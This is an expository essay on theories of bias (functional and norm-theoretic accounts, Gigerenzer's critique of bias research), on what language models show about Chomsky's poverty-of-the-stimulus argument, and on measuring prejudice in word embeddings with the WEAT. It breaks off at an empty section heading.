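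Johnson's main example comes from vision. A grey disc on a page, pale at the top and dark at the bottom, could be a bump lit from above, a dent lit from below, or a flat disc with printed shading. All three would produce the same image on the retina, yet most people see a bump because the visual system assumes that light comes from above. This assumption works well for animals that live under the sun. For a deep-sea creature whose light came from cracks in the sea floor, the opposite assumption would work better, and the same disc would look like a dent. The disc on the page is flat, so here the assumption produces an illusion.

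People can't discover this assumption by looking into their own minds. Vision scientists had to find it by investigation. Johnson concludes that a bias needn't be a belief that anyone would admit to, and applies the idea to social bias with an invented case in which three evaluators reject Mary's application to study mathematics:

- Mr. T has written books arguing that women are naturally worse at abstract thought.
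- Ms. O sincerely supports equality, but Mary just seems less suitable to her, for reasons she can't give.
- MatGPT, an imaginary program, compares applicants with successful past students, most of whom were men.

Each goes from the fact that Mary is a woman to the verdict that she is unsuitable. On the functional account they therefore share a bias, although it is a belief in Mr. T, an unconscious association in Ms. O, and a measure of similarity in MatGPT. One person can also have the same bias in two forms, such as a belief that men are dangerous and a tendency to see an unclear object in a man's hand as a weapon. Johnson suggests that argument can weaken the belief, while the habit of perception needs exposure to counterexamples, so removing one may leave the other in place.

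Since the assumption about light is useful and the assumption about Mary is harmful, the account also needs a theory of what makes a bias bad. Antony's view is that biases do harm when they operate in the wrong environment. A bent coin is harmless in a magic show, but it does harm when people bet on it believing it is fair. People tend to assume that members of a kind share a hidden nature, which helps children learn about ducks. The same tendency leads adults to accept that "ticks carry Lyme disease", although only a tiny fraction of ticks do. It can also lead people to believe that the crimes of a few members of an unfamiliar religious or ethnic group reflect the nature of all its members.

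This theory explains a good deal, but it brings back the standards that the functional account set aside. We can't say an environment is wrong for a bias without some idea of what the bias ought to help people find out or do. Antony also treats one kind of bad bias separately, the bias towards conclusions that one wants to be true. Tobacco companies shouldn't pay for research on smoking, because they have a stake in the result. A better environment might restrain this bias, but wishful thinking would still be a bad way to learn.

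### Bias as departure from a norm

In *Bias* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly defends a *norm-theoretic account*, on which a bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. The norm may concern morality, practical decisions or what to believe. A referee who makes random mistakes is incompetent but not biased, because the mistakes are not systematic.

This account explains why calling someone biased is usually an accusation, and why the accused often makes the same charge in return. Two people who accept different norms will each see the other as departing from the right one. The account also suggests that people find little bias in themselves because they compare their conduct with norms they already accept, and it tends to fit.

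Even on this account, a biased person may be doing the right thing. A review of Kelly's book in Public Discourse (2023) gives the example of a basketball referee who learns that terrorists will murder his family unless he fixes the deciding game of the finals. If he fixes it, he is biased in the pejorative sense, yet morality and reason require him to. His bias is a fault by the norms of refereeing, but a more important norm outweighs them.

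Some systematic departures from norms don't look like biases. Johnson mentions someone who always mispronounces "Gödel" as "girdle". A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds a referee who always confuses two kinds of foul, equally for both teams, and a person who always commits the same logical fallacy. Kelly defends his account as an *explication*, a tidied-up version of a concept that may depart from ordinary usage at the margins. The reviewer replies that logical fallacies are too large a category to be marginal.

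Kelly's idea of *symmetry* is more helpful. Many typical biases involve treating like cases differently. The confused referee treats both teams alike, so calling him biased sounds wrong. But symmetry isn't always a virtue. The reviewer recalls a football player's remark that his coach, Vince Lombardi, treated everyone the same, "just like dogs". And Buridan's ass, the donkey in the old philosophical story, will starve between two identical bales of hay unless it treats them differently, and the learner with four surviving rules is in the same position.

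A more serious complaint is that, on this account, we can't say who is biased until we know which norms are genuine. Two people can agree on everything a judge did and still disagree about whether the judge was biased. Kelly doesn't make bias a matter of opinion, because a norm can be genuine whether or not people accept it. But calling one side biased can't settle a moral dispute, because anyone who makes the charge has already assumed an answer.

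Kelly's *In Defense of Bias* (2025) replies to Johnson by objecting to the functional account that many paradigm cases of bias are not best understood as involving underdetermination. A referee who plainly sees a foul by the home team and lets it pass would be such a case, because the evidence settles whether there was a foul. A defender of the functional account could answer that it concerns how people reach conclusions, and that this referee reached the right conclusion and then acted against it. This answers the objection, but the account can then no longer claim to cover every kind of bias.

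### Is there a neutral sense of the word?

The assumption that light comes from above usually gives the right answer, so it is hard to describe as a departure from a norm. Kelly deals with such cases by distinguishing a pejorative sense of "bias" from a non-pejorative one. Kelly relies on this distinction twice, to defend the norm-theoretic account against counterexamples and to answer the sceptic, who asks how we know that the world around us is real. Kelly concedes that we are biased against the idea that it is all an illusion, but holds that we can still know the idea is false. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues that the distinction fails in both places, and also doubts that "bias" has a non-pejorative sense at all. Kelly replies that some non-evaluative uses of the word are legitimate.

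The bent coin supports Kelly less than it seems to, because we call it biased for falling short of a standard for fair coins, even if nobody minds. Mitchell's use of the word is a better example, because he defined "bias" as a technical term and his argument doesn't depend on the everyday meaning. The argument would work just as well if we replaced "bias" with "preference" throughout the story of the oats. So Berker may be right about ordinary English, but that would make no difference to the theory of learning.

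People can reason badly when they switch between the two senses without noticing. Someone might argue that every learner is biased, that bias is unfair, and that every learner is therefore unfair. Someone else might excuse a prejudiced program by saying that all learning needs bias. Both arguments use "bias" first in Mitchell's sense and then in the pejorative sense.

*Values in Machine Learning* examines a similar step. Johnson argues that induction always requires assumptions that go beyond the evidence, and a textbook concludes that machine learning models are "deeply value-laden" because they use induction. But an assumption can go beyond the evidence without expressing a value. Preferring "hot" to "chot" doesn't imply a view about what is good or fair, unless we count simplicity as a value. Moral values do enter elsewhere, such as when a designer decides which of two mistakes would be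 worse.

### Belief bias

The accounts differ on two harder cases. Evans and colleagues found one in their students, who tended to judge an argument by whether its conclusion was believable.

Belief bias fits the functional account poorly. The premises of a syllogism settle whether the conclusion follows, so the evidence doesn't underdetermine the answer. A defender can say that the answer is still open for a student who hasn't worked it out, and that the student relies on belief to choose one. This is plausible, but it stretches the idea of underdetermination to cover conclusive evidence that the student hasn't thought through.

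The norm-theoretic account fits better at first, because the norm is to accept only conclusions that follow from the premises, and the students departed from it in a consistent direction. But we then have to explain why this is a bias when always committing the same fallacy is only a mistake. One answer is symmetry. The students treated equally valid arguments differently because of their subject matter, whereas someone who accepts every argument of the form "if p then q; q; therefore p" is wrong each time but treats them all alike.

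Whether belief bias is a fault depends on the question. If an argument is valid, its premises can't all be true unless its conclusion is, so

P(all the premises) ≤ P(conclusion)

A person who gives the conclusion of a valid argument a 5% chance of being true should give at most a 5% chance that all the premises are true. An unbelievable conclusion is therefore a strong reason to doubt a premise in everyday life. But the students had to judge whether the argument was valid, and an unbelievable conclusion is no reason to think it invalid. They made errors by the standard of that task, even if the habit behind those errors is useful elsewhere.

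### An accurate statistic

Suppose that 60% of the men and 40% of the women who start a certain course finish it, and that the records are accurate. An admissions officer wants to know whether Mary will finish. She has passed an entrance test that 90% of those who will finish pass, along with 10% of those who won't, and these figures are the same for men and women. By Bayes' theorem, Mary's chance of finishing is

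(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 0.86

For a man with the same result it is about 0.93. The test has reduced the difference between them from 20 percentage points to about seven. May the officer still prefer the man?

On the functional account, the officer has a bias in the neutral sense, because the officer uses facts about a group to fill a gap in what they know about Mary. Antony adds that such generalisations may be true only because of injustice. If women leave the course because it forces them to choose between their studies and their children, the statistic is a poor guide to how Mary would do under fair conditions. It can also mislead as an explanation, since the answer "because women don't finish" suggests that the cause lies in women's nature and so draws attention away from how the course treats them.

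However, the officer may only want to know who will finish under present conditions, and the statistic is relevant to that. To condemn its use, we need a norm under which the officer should ask a different question or should not act on the answer.

The norm-theoretic account supplies too many norms. An officer who ignores the statistic departs from the norm of believing what the evidence supports, while an officer who uses it departs from the norm that nobody should lose a place because of their sex. Appealing to symmetry can't settle which norm should prevail, because the dispute is about whether a man and a woman with the same result are relevantly alike. In his talk *Some Surprising Truths about Bias*, Kelly accepts that such conflicts occur. He argues that rationality sometimes requires a person to be biased in the pejorative sense, and that people can count as biased because of the society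 they live in, even if their thinking is faultless.

The officer can respect both norms, because one governs belief and the other governs how to treat people. The officer can believe that the chances are 86% and 93% and still owe both applicants the same decision. Slightly fewer of the admitted students will then finish. Whether fairness is worth the loss is a moral question that isn't resolved by either account of bias.

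Hiding the applicants' sex wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Johnson's fourth evaluator, Dr. R, avoids information about sex and relies only on standardised test scores. If women score lower because they have had less access to test preparation, the scores carry some information about sex and so act as a *proxy* for it. Johnson argues that the functional account can then count Dr. R as biased, even though nothing in Dr. R's thinking refers to women.

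### Choosing the wrong norm

Psychologists who measure bias also have to choose a norm, and Gigerenzer (2018), in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, argues that they often choose badly. In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began experiments on the mental shortcuts people use and the errors that result. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, object that virtually every experiment in this tradition aimed to show people violating some law of logic or probability. Gigerenzer calls the result a "bias bias", a tendency to find systematic biases where there are none.

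The best example involves coins. Most people think that heads, heads, tails (HHT) is a more likely string than three heads in a row (HHH). Psychologists have called this a fallacy, because any particular string of three tosses has a probability of one in eight. But suppose that someone tosses a coin four times and looks for each string anywhere in the sequence. There are 16 equally likely sequences:

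- HHT appears in four of them: HHTH, HHTT, HHHT and THHT.
- HHH appears in three: HHHH, HHHT and THHH.

HHH can overlap with itself, so HHHH contains it twice. Under these conditions people are right. For example, in 20 tosses, the chance of seeing HHHT at least once is about 75%, while for HHHH it is about 50%. Gigerenzer argues that people normally meet short strings inside longer sequences, and that the psychologists therefore judged a sound intuition by the wrong standard.

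A similar oversight affected research on the "hot hand", the belief that a basketball player who has just scored several times is more likely to score again. In 1985 Gilovich and colleagues had 26 players take 100 shots each. They found that for nearly all the players, hits and misses were about equally common after three hits, and concluded that the hot hand was an illusion. But chance alone doesn't produce equal proportions in a short sequence. Six of the 16 sequences of four tosses contain two heads in a row with another toss after them. Work out for each sequence how often heads comes next, and the average is

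(1 + ½ + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 6 ≈ 0.42

A player who scores half the time after a streak is therefore doing better than chance predicts. Miller and Sanjurjo reanalysed the data with this correction and found that a hot hand raised players' scoring by about 11 percentage points.

Gigerenzer also accuses researchers of mistaking random error for systematic error. In a well-known study, 39 students estimated how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. They seemed to overestimate rare causes, such as botulism, and underestimate common ones, such as heart disease. But random error alone can produce this pattern, which statisticians call regression toward the mean. When two sets of figures match only loosely, items at the extremes of one set tend to be less extreme in the other. In the 1880s Francis Galton found that the sons of short fathers were on average taller than their fathers,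 but also that the fathers of short sons were on average taller than their sons. Similarly, estimates tend to be too high for the rarest causes of death and too low for the most common. When Hertwig and colleagues replicated the study, they found the usual bias if they predicted the estimates from the true figures, but people seemed to have the opposite bias if they predicted the true figures from the estimates. Gigerenzer concludes that the data support neither bias, since they can't support both.

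Johnson pairs Gigerenzer with the functional account because both emphasise how useful shortcuts can be. But Gigerenzer, much like Kelly, defines a bias as a systematic discrepancy from a true value or norm. Gigerenzer's complaint makes sense only if some norms are right for a task and others are wrong.

Gigerenzer's defence could also excuse too much. For almost any wrong answer, someone can find a different question that it would answer correctly, just as Margolis could always find an everyday situation to justify a mistake in the card puzzle. The coin case can be used to test the defence, because Gigerenzer accepts that the two strings are equally likely when they are as long as the whole sequence. If people were responding only to the statistics of longer sequences, they should stop preferring the mixed string in that case. Kahneman and Tversky asked a similar question about whole sequences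 in 1972, using the exact order of births in families with six children. Most people thought that one particular order with five boys and a girl would be rarer than one with three of each. The two are about equally likely, and the norm was the right one to apply on this question, so their answer was a mistake.

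## Does learning a grammar require a bias built for language?

The sentences a child hears while learning English fit more than one grammar. Yet children who hear quite different sentences end up with much the same grammar, so they must share an inductive bias, a tendency to favor some of the grammars that fit over others. The linguist Noam Chomsky has argued since the 1960s that part of this bias is innate and specific to language. His opponents think that general ways of learning are enough. Language models are relevant to this dispute because they write grammatical English although nobody built a grammar into them.

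Millière and Buckner separate two of Chomsky's claims. The first is that statistics about words can't capture grammar. The second is that the language children hear doesn't fully determine the grammar, so children must have innate constraints. The second could be true even if the first is false.

### Colorless green ideas

In 1957 Chomsky pointed out that English speakers recognise "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as grammatical, though it is nonsense, but reject the same words in reverse order. Presumably nobody had written either string before, so a model that only counted which words follow which would score both as equally remote from English. Chomsky concluded that a sentence can be grammatical without being frequent. For decades, many linguists believed that no one could learn a grammar from data alone.

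The example works well against counting word pairs, but less well against a statistical model that also sorts words into classes. Such a model can compute

P(next word | last word) = Σ P(class | last word) × P(next word | class)

where the sum runs over all the classes. It may never have met "green ideas", but nouns often follow "green" and "ideas" is a noun, so the pair gets a fair probability. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, mention that Pereira tried a class-based model on Chomsky's sentence in 2000. It gave the sentence a much higher probability than an ungrammatical shuffle of the same words.

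Grammar also links words that are far apart. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", not the nearer noun, "cabinet". In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016), Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg tested recurrent networks, an older design that reads one word at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. They found that misleading nouns like "cabinet" could make a network do worse than chance, and concluded that learning to predict the next word wasn't enough to teach agreement.

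Gulordava and colleagues trained more carefully tuned networks on 90 million words of Wikipedia in each of four languages and got better results. A network might get "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark" right only because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. To prevent this, the researchers replaced each content word with a random word of the same grammatical form. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The network was right if it gave "finds" a higher probability than "find", so guessing would score 50%.

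| | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentences | 92.1% | 81.0% | 94.7% | 96.1% |
| Nonsense sentences | 85.5% | 74.1% | 80.8% | 88.8% |
| Nonsense, network limited to five words at a time | 78.0% | 58.2% | 77.5% | 85.7% |
| Nonsense, counts of five-word strings | 52.8% | 43.4% | 61.7% | 56.8% |

Italian speakers scored 88.4% on the same nonsense sentences, only slightly better than the network. But in Russian, a network that was given only five words at a time did almost as well as the full one, so most of the full network's success there didn't depend on distant words. Distant words mattered more in English, where the test used only 41 original sentences.

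Ahuja and colleagues later ruled out a simpler explanation. Millière and Buckner report that Ahuja's team trained models only on text in which every verb stood next to its subject. The models still chose the right verb forms when many words separated verb and subject.

Results like these refute the first claim. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, call the modern version of that claim the "String Statistics Strawman". This version assumes that a system trained on strings of words can represent only strings of words. By the same logic, people could represent only sounds, because they learn to speak from sounds.

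### The poverty of the stimulus

Chomsky's second claim is about how children learn to form questions. To turn "The man has seen the cat" into a question, an English speaker moves "has" to the front. A child who hears many such questions might learn to move the *first* auxiliary (a word such as "is" or "has") or the auxiliary of the *main clause*. The two rules give different results for "The man who is going has seen the cat". The first produces "Is the man who going has seen the cat?", and the second produces "Has the man who is going seen the cat?" Children learn the second rule, although they rarely hear sentences that distinguish the two.

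Warstadt and Bowman (2020), in *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?*, set out the *poverty-of-the-stimulus argument* roughly as follows:

1. People form hypotheses about grammar through innate biases or by learning from data.
2. They prefer rules about sentence structure to equally simple rules about word order.
3. The language that children hear favours neither kind of rule.
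4. Therefore the preference is innate.

Critics mostly dispute the third step. Even if children rarely hear the decisive questions, the rest of the language may provide indirect evidence. For example, verbs that agree with distant subjects show that structure matters in English, so a child might expect it to matter in questions too.

Warstadt and Bowman tested whether a network could learn this preference from text. They took BERT, which learns by filling in missing words, and trained it to tell good questions from bad ones. In all the training examples, the main clause's auxiliary was also the last one in the original statement, so a rule about structure and a rule about order gave the same answers. In the test sentences, the two rules gave different answers. The structural rule produces "Has the man seen the cat who is going?", while a rule that fronts the last auxiliary produces "Is the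 man has seen the cat who going?"

In each of 20 repetitions of this training, BERT classified more than 99% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 25% for random answers. In a second task, about words such as "himself", the median score was over 92%.

BERT might have learned these two rules from ordinary text, so a third task used an arbitrary rule that ordinary text would not teach. BERT had to identify whether the verb in a subordinate clause was in the past tense. Its median score was over 99%, which suggests that it was biased toward structural rules even when the rule was new. It failed a fourth task, about where "any" can appear after a negative, with a median score of about 0%. People also misjudge some sentences of this kind.

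BERT might still have used some accidental feature of the sentences. Warstadt and Bowman assume that such a feature would have a one in four chance of matching the structural rule in each task. The chance of a match in at least three of the four would then be

4 × (1/4)³ × (3/4) + (1/4)⁴ ≈ 0.05

This is only a rough guide, because the tasks may share features and nobody knows the true chance of a match.

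They also did not compare BERT with a version that lacked its earlier training on text. They rely instead on *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus* (2018), in which McCoy, Frank and Linzen trained networks on a small artificial fragment of English. Five of the six network designs tended to follow the word-order rule for questions. But Futrell and Mahowald report that when Ahuja and colleagues used the same data with a more realistic training objective, networks learned the structural rule. The outcome therefore depends on the training objective as well as the data.

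BERT's preference is an inductive bias, but BERT seems to have acquired it from text. The argument from the scarcity of decisive questions to an innate preference leaves out this possibility. Its conclusion could still be right about children, who hear far less language than BERT was trained on.

### Brackets before words

If a learner does need a structural bias, we can ask which one helps most. One prominent proposal is *recursion*, the ability to put a phrase inside another of the same kind, as in "the lawyer that the man that the dog bit hired". Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023), in *Injecting structural hints*, tested this by giving networks different biases before they saw any human language. They first trained each network on a billion meaningless symbols, arranged in one of four ways:

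- *Nested* pairs work like well-formed brackets, as in ( [ ] ).
- *Crossing* pairs also open and close, but can overlap, as in ( [ ) ].
- In the *repetition* language, every ten random symbols appear twice in a row.
- The *random* language has no order at all.

They then trained the networks on Wikipedia in English, Japanese and Basque, and measured their *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

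perplexity = exp(−average of ln P(next token))

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20.

In all three languages, networks that began with crossing pairs did best, followed by nested pairs, repetition and random symbols. The distance between paired symbols can't explain why crossing pairs did better than nested ones, because Papadimitriou and Jurafsky matched it across the nested and crossing languages. Making 1% of the nested symbols cross improved perplexity by five points on average, and making 10% cross improved it by nine.

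Human languages have crossing links too. Swiss German can list several nouns and then the verbs that go with them in the same order, and a pronoun can refer to something outside its own phrase. Recursion helps a network learn a language, but it isn't the most helpful bias here. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky warn that this doesn't show which biases people have. They also don't know whether the crossing symbols helped with grammar or with something else, such as following a topic.

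### Languages no child could learn

In a 2023 essay in *The New York Times*, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull made a different charge, that programs like ChatGPT learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". Linguists think children could never acquire certain languages, such as ones whose rules depend on counting words. If models learn these as easily as English, their success with English can't explain why human languages are the way they are.

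In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this by altering English text and training a small network, GPT-2, from scratch on each version. In one version, every sentence had its own random word order. Another used a fixed but arbitrary order for all sentences of the same length. Others reversed the order of some or all of the words. In a counting version, the ending that shows whether a verb is singular or plural appeared four words after the verb, as in "He clean his very messy bookshelf S", where S marks the singular.

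The networks learned ordinary English most efficiently. Random orders were hardest, followed by the fixed arbitrary ones, but the reversed and counting versions were only slightly harder than comparable English. In a closer test of the counting rule, networks predicted the ending better when it came straight after the verb, though they also learned to predict it four words later. Kallini and colleagues explain the results by *information locality*, the tendency of words that help predict one another to be close together, which most of the altered languages disrupt.

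The random order is a poor test, since it would be hard for any learner. Ten different words can appear in 3,628,800 orders, and nobody can predict which one will come up. A reversal or fixed shuffle, by contrast, loses no information, because someone who knew the rule could undo it. If f is the rearrangement, then

P(f(sentence) in the altered language) = P(sentence in English)

and a perfect predictor would have the same perplexity on both. When GPT-2 does worse on the altered text, the cause must be its biases or its limited training.

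Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, object that the fixed shuffle uses a different arbitrary word order for every sentence length, so anyone would find it harder than English. They think the impossible languages that the models learned almost as easily as English matter more, because a model of human learning shouldn't learn them that easily. Futrell and Mahowald reply that every altered version was harder than English. Both sides are right about the results, but the reversal and counting languages were only slightly harder, which supports Bowers and Mitchell because these languages test Chomsky's claim more directly than a shuffle does.

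*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) cites Tim Hunter's objection that the comparison didn't include languages with rules based on phrases. In the control for the counting test, for instance, the ending comes straight after the verb, which is also a counting rule, with a count of zero.

### Other languages and larger models

Later experiments have disagreed. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, trained GPT-2 on 12 languages and on shuffled or reversed versions of each. In 11 of the 12, the real language had a lower average perplexity than all its altered versions throughout training. The exception was Italian, where swapping neighbouring tokens made no significant difference. But real Russian, Turkish and Arabic had higher perplexity than English with its words shuffled in groups of three, so no level of perplexity separates possible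 languages from impossible ones. Yang and colleagues call the result a "soft preference".

Ziv and colleagues found no reliable difference in how easily GPT-2 learned real and impossible languages. They compared nine languages with six altered versions of each, and GPT-2 learned the real language more easily in 28 of the 54 comparisons, where chance would give 27. In seven of the nine languages, it learned the real word order no more easily than its exact reverse. Most of the differences were tiny, so it would be misleading to say that GPT-2 learned impossible languages more easily.

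The researchers divided text into tokens differently and used different training settings, which they admit could have changed the results. They argue that a real test of humanlike bias shouldn't be so sensitive to these choices. This criticism of the method is fair, but it applies equally to their own negative result.

Model size may matter too. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much higher perplexity was on altered English than on ordinary English in models with up to 14 billion weights.

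| | GPT-2 (small) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 83.9% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.4% | 39.3% |
| Fixed arbitrary order | 58.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 22.5% | 17.0% |
| Verb ending four words late | 32.9% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 1.2% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models master impossible languages as long as the meaning is recoverable. However, the larger models had already learned English before this training, so they could learn the alteration rather than a whole language from scratch. Comparing models from different families also mixes the effect of size with the effects of other differences. Within the Qwen family, the gap for the fixed arbitrary order shrank only in the largest model.

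The 2023 charge is therefore too strong for shuffled languages, at least in small networks, but it is close to the truth for reversal and counting. Any preferences language models have don't reliably separate the languages people can learn from those they can't.

### Hard limits and soft preferences

In April 2026, Futrell and Mahowald published a response to comments from linguists, psychologists and others on their article in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. They argue that the biases needed to learn a language may be softer, and less specific to language, than Chomsky's followers have assumed. They don't claim that language models rule out innate biases.

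In Bayesian terms, a hard limit gives some grammars a starting probability of zero, which no evidence can raise, while a soft preference gives them a low probability that evidence can raise. Suppose a learner begins by treating a structural rule as 1,000 times more likely than a counting rule, then hears ten sentences that are each twice as likely under the counting rule. Together, those sentences favour the counting rule by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to one, just enough to outweigh the preference. Such a learner would rarely adopt a counting rule by mistake but could learn one from enough examples.

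Some evidence from networks fits this view. *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues in which models took longer to learn languages with unusual word orders, but eventually predicted them about as well as real languages.

Futrell and Mahowald doubt that even people have a hard limit on which languages they can learn. In an experiment by Musso and colleagues, people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. A Chomskyan can reply that people may learn such rules as puzzles, without using their capacity for language. Ziv and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that people use different brain regions for possible and impossible languages.

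Two other commentators, Rawski and Heinz, question the distinction. They argue that every learner has some hard limits and that a network's biases are specific to its design. Futrell and Mahowald reply that this makes the terms trivial. A bias is specific to language, in the usual sense, only if it restricts the learner to language or helps mainly with language. The transformer's biases do neither, because it also learns from images and protein sequences.

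This answer supports the distinction but doesn't show which biases children have. Futrell and Mahowald allow that soft biases may be innate and specific to language. They would rather use the successes and failures of models to find useful biases than treat impossible languages as a pass-or-fail test. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) proposes doing this by repeatedly changing the design of models until they better separate possible from impossible languages.

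### How much language does a child hear?

The best Chomskyan reply is that language models are trained on far more words than children hear. Estimates of how many words a child hears by the age of five range from about 6 million to 60 million. A training set of 3 trillion words is 100,000 times as large as the 30 million words a child might hear. Bowers and Mitchell take this difference as a sign that models lack the innate biases that let children learn quickly.

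Models and children also learn from different kinds of data. Models learn from text already divided into tokens, while children have to find the words in a stream of speech. But children can usually see what people are talking about, and they can talk back. Blind children also learn to speak, so sight can't be essential. Still, these differences make it unfair to compare models with children by word counts alone.

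Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, trained networks on 10, 30 and 50 million words, about three quarters of them transcribed speech. They tested four parts of English grammar for which children seem to hear too little evidence. These included the rule for forming questions, for which they found direct evidence in only 0.22% of sentences, and the rule that allows "When do you wanna laugh?" but not "Who do you wanna laugh?", for which they found none.

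Networks did better than chance with only 10 million words, so a learner can learn some grammar from indirect evidence even with only as much language as a child gets. But as the number of words increased, the networks improved less efficiently than children do. This comparison is rough because the children and networks took different tests. Yang and colleagues also added three biases to the networks, two of them specific to language. The biases improved the networks' grammar in general but didn't consistently help with the four hard cases.

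Language models thus refute the claim that statistics can't capture grammar. They also weaken the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, because a learner can prefer structural rules without being born with that preference. But they haven't refuted the claim that children need an innate bias for language to learn as fast as they do. If a network with only general biases learned from a child's experience as efficiently as a child does, that would be strong evidence against the claim. If adding a bias for language made networks that efficient, that would support it. Neither has happened so far, and Bowers and Mitchell report that a recent attempt by McCoy and Griffiths to give networks something like a universal grammar didn't greatly reduce the data they needed.

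## Does language carry prejudice into whatever learns from it?

Text that teaches a network grammar also teaches it which words keep company, for instance that "nurse" tends to appear near words for women. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, argued that anything that learns the meanings of words from ordinary language will pick up its speakers' prejudices too. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

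1. The meaning of a word is the way people use it.
2. The way people use words reflects regularities in their culture, such as that they prefer flowers to insects and that most nurses are women.
3. A learner that gets meanings from use therefore gets these regularities as well.
4. Some of the regularities are prejudices, but nothing in the data marks which ones.
5. So the learner acquires prejudices, and an algorithm alone can't remove them.

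"Bias" here means any such regularity, and "prejudice" means a harmful one. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues hold that people can identify a prejudice only by its bad consequences. A historian studying old advertisements could use the link between women and nursing to work out who did which jobs. The same link would do harm in a program that assesses job applicants.

The next year, the journal *Science* published a revised version, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan's *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017). The researchers had dropped the word "necessarily" from the title, and in the abstract they now attributed the biases to "text corpora" (collections of text) instead of "language itself". In an update to a 2016 blog post with the draft's title, Bryson calls the published article more accurate and says the team is "slightly mortified" by parts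 of the draft. The draft's claim about every learner and every language is much harder to support than the published claim, which is about what the researchers found in certain collections of text.

### Measuring associations between words

The researchers based their method on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which psychologists introduced in 1998. People sort words as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. In one round, flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects share a key with unpleasant words. In another round, the pairings are swapped. Most people are faster in the first round, and psychologists take this as a sign that they associate flowers with pleasant things.

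The researchers used the closeness of words in an embedding in place of reaction times. The embeddings came from GloVe, a program that had processed 840 billion words of web text and represented each word by 300 numbers. The researchers measured the closeness of two words by the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

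The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) takes two sets of target words, X and Y, such as flowers and insects, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Each target word w gets a score:

s(w) = mean similarity of w to the words in A − mean similarity of w to the words in B

The effect size compares the two target sets:

effect size = (mean score in X − mean score in Y) / standard deviation of all the scores

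Suppose that two flowers score 0.30 and 0.20, and two insects score −0.10 and 0.00. The means are 0.25 and −0.05, which differ by 0.30. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.158, so the effect size is

0.30 / 0.158 ≈ 1.90

The maximum is 2, which would require all the flowers to share one score and all the insects to share another. The formula divides by the spread of the scores, so it measures how cleanly the two sets separate rather than the size of the gap between them. If every score were one tenth as large, the result would still be 1.90.

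To rule out chance, the researchers also calculated how often randomly dividing the same target words into two equal sets would produce a bigger difference. For flowers and insects, this would happen less than once in ten million times.

The draft reports these effect sizes, next to those from earlier experiments on people.

| Association | People (IAT) | Embeddings (WEAT) |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
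| Musical instruments pleasant, weapons unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American names pleasant, African American names unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Men's names with careers, women's names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Male words with mathematics, female words with arts | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Male words with science, female words with arts | 1.47 | 1.24 |

The effects in the two columns have the same direction, but their sizes aren't comparable because the IAT figures depend on how much reaction times vary, and the WEAT figures on how much the associations vary from word to word. The 1.81 for careers and family therefore doesn't mean that the web is more prejudiced than the people who took the test.

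The researchers also tested names from a field experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to 1,300 job advertisements, changing only the applicants' names. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview than those with African American names. In the embeddings, the European American names were also closer to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50. The same preference appears in text and in hiring, but this doesn't show that text caused the employers' choices.

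The embeddings also contain accurate information. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues scored 50 occupations by how much closer each was to female words than to male words. The scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation, according to official American figures for 2015. For first names that both sexes use, such as Kelly and Tracy, the correlation with census figures was 0.84. The embeddings thus contain facts about employment and prejudices about names in the same form, as distances between words.

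Bryson (2017) argues in *We Didn't Prove Prejudice Is True (A Role for Consciousness)* that some biases reflect parts of history and others are simply false, replying to a person who said Bryson's team had proved prejudices true. People strongly associate "good" with the right hand and "bad" with the left, although for centuries hardly anyone in Europe has believed that the left side is bad. Bryson also suggests that stereotypes may just be real regularities that society has decided to change. The left-hand association is a counterexample, because it preserves an old belief rather than a fact about hands.

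### Is bias part of meaning?

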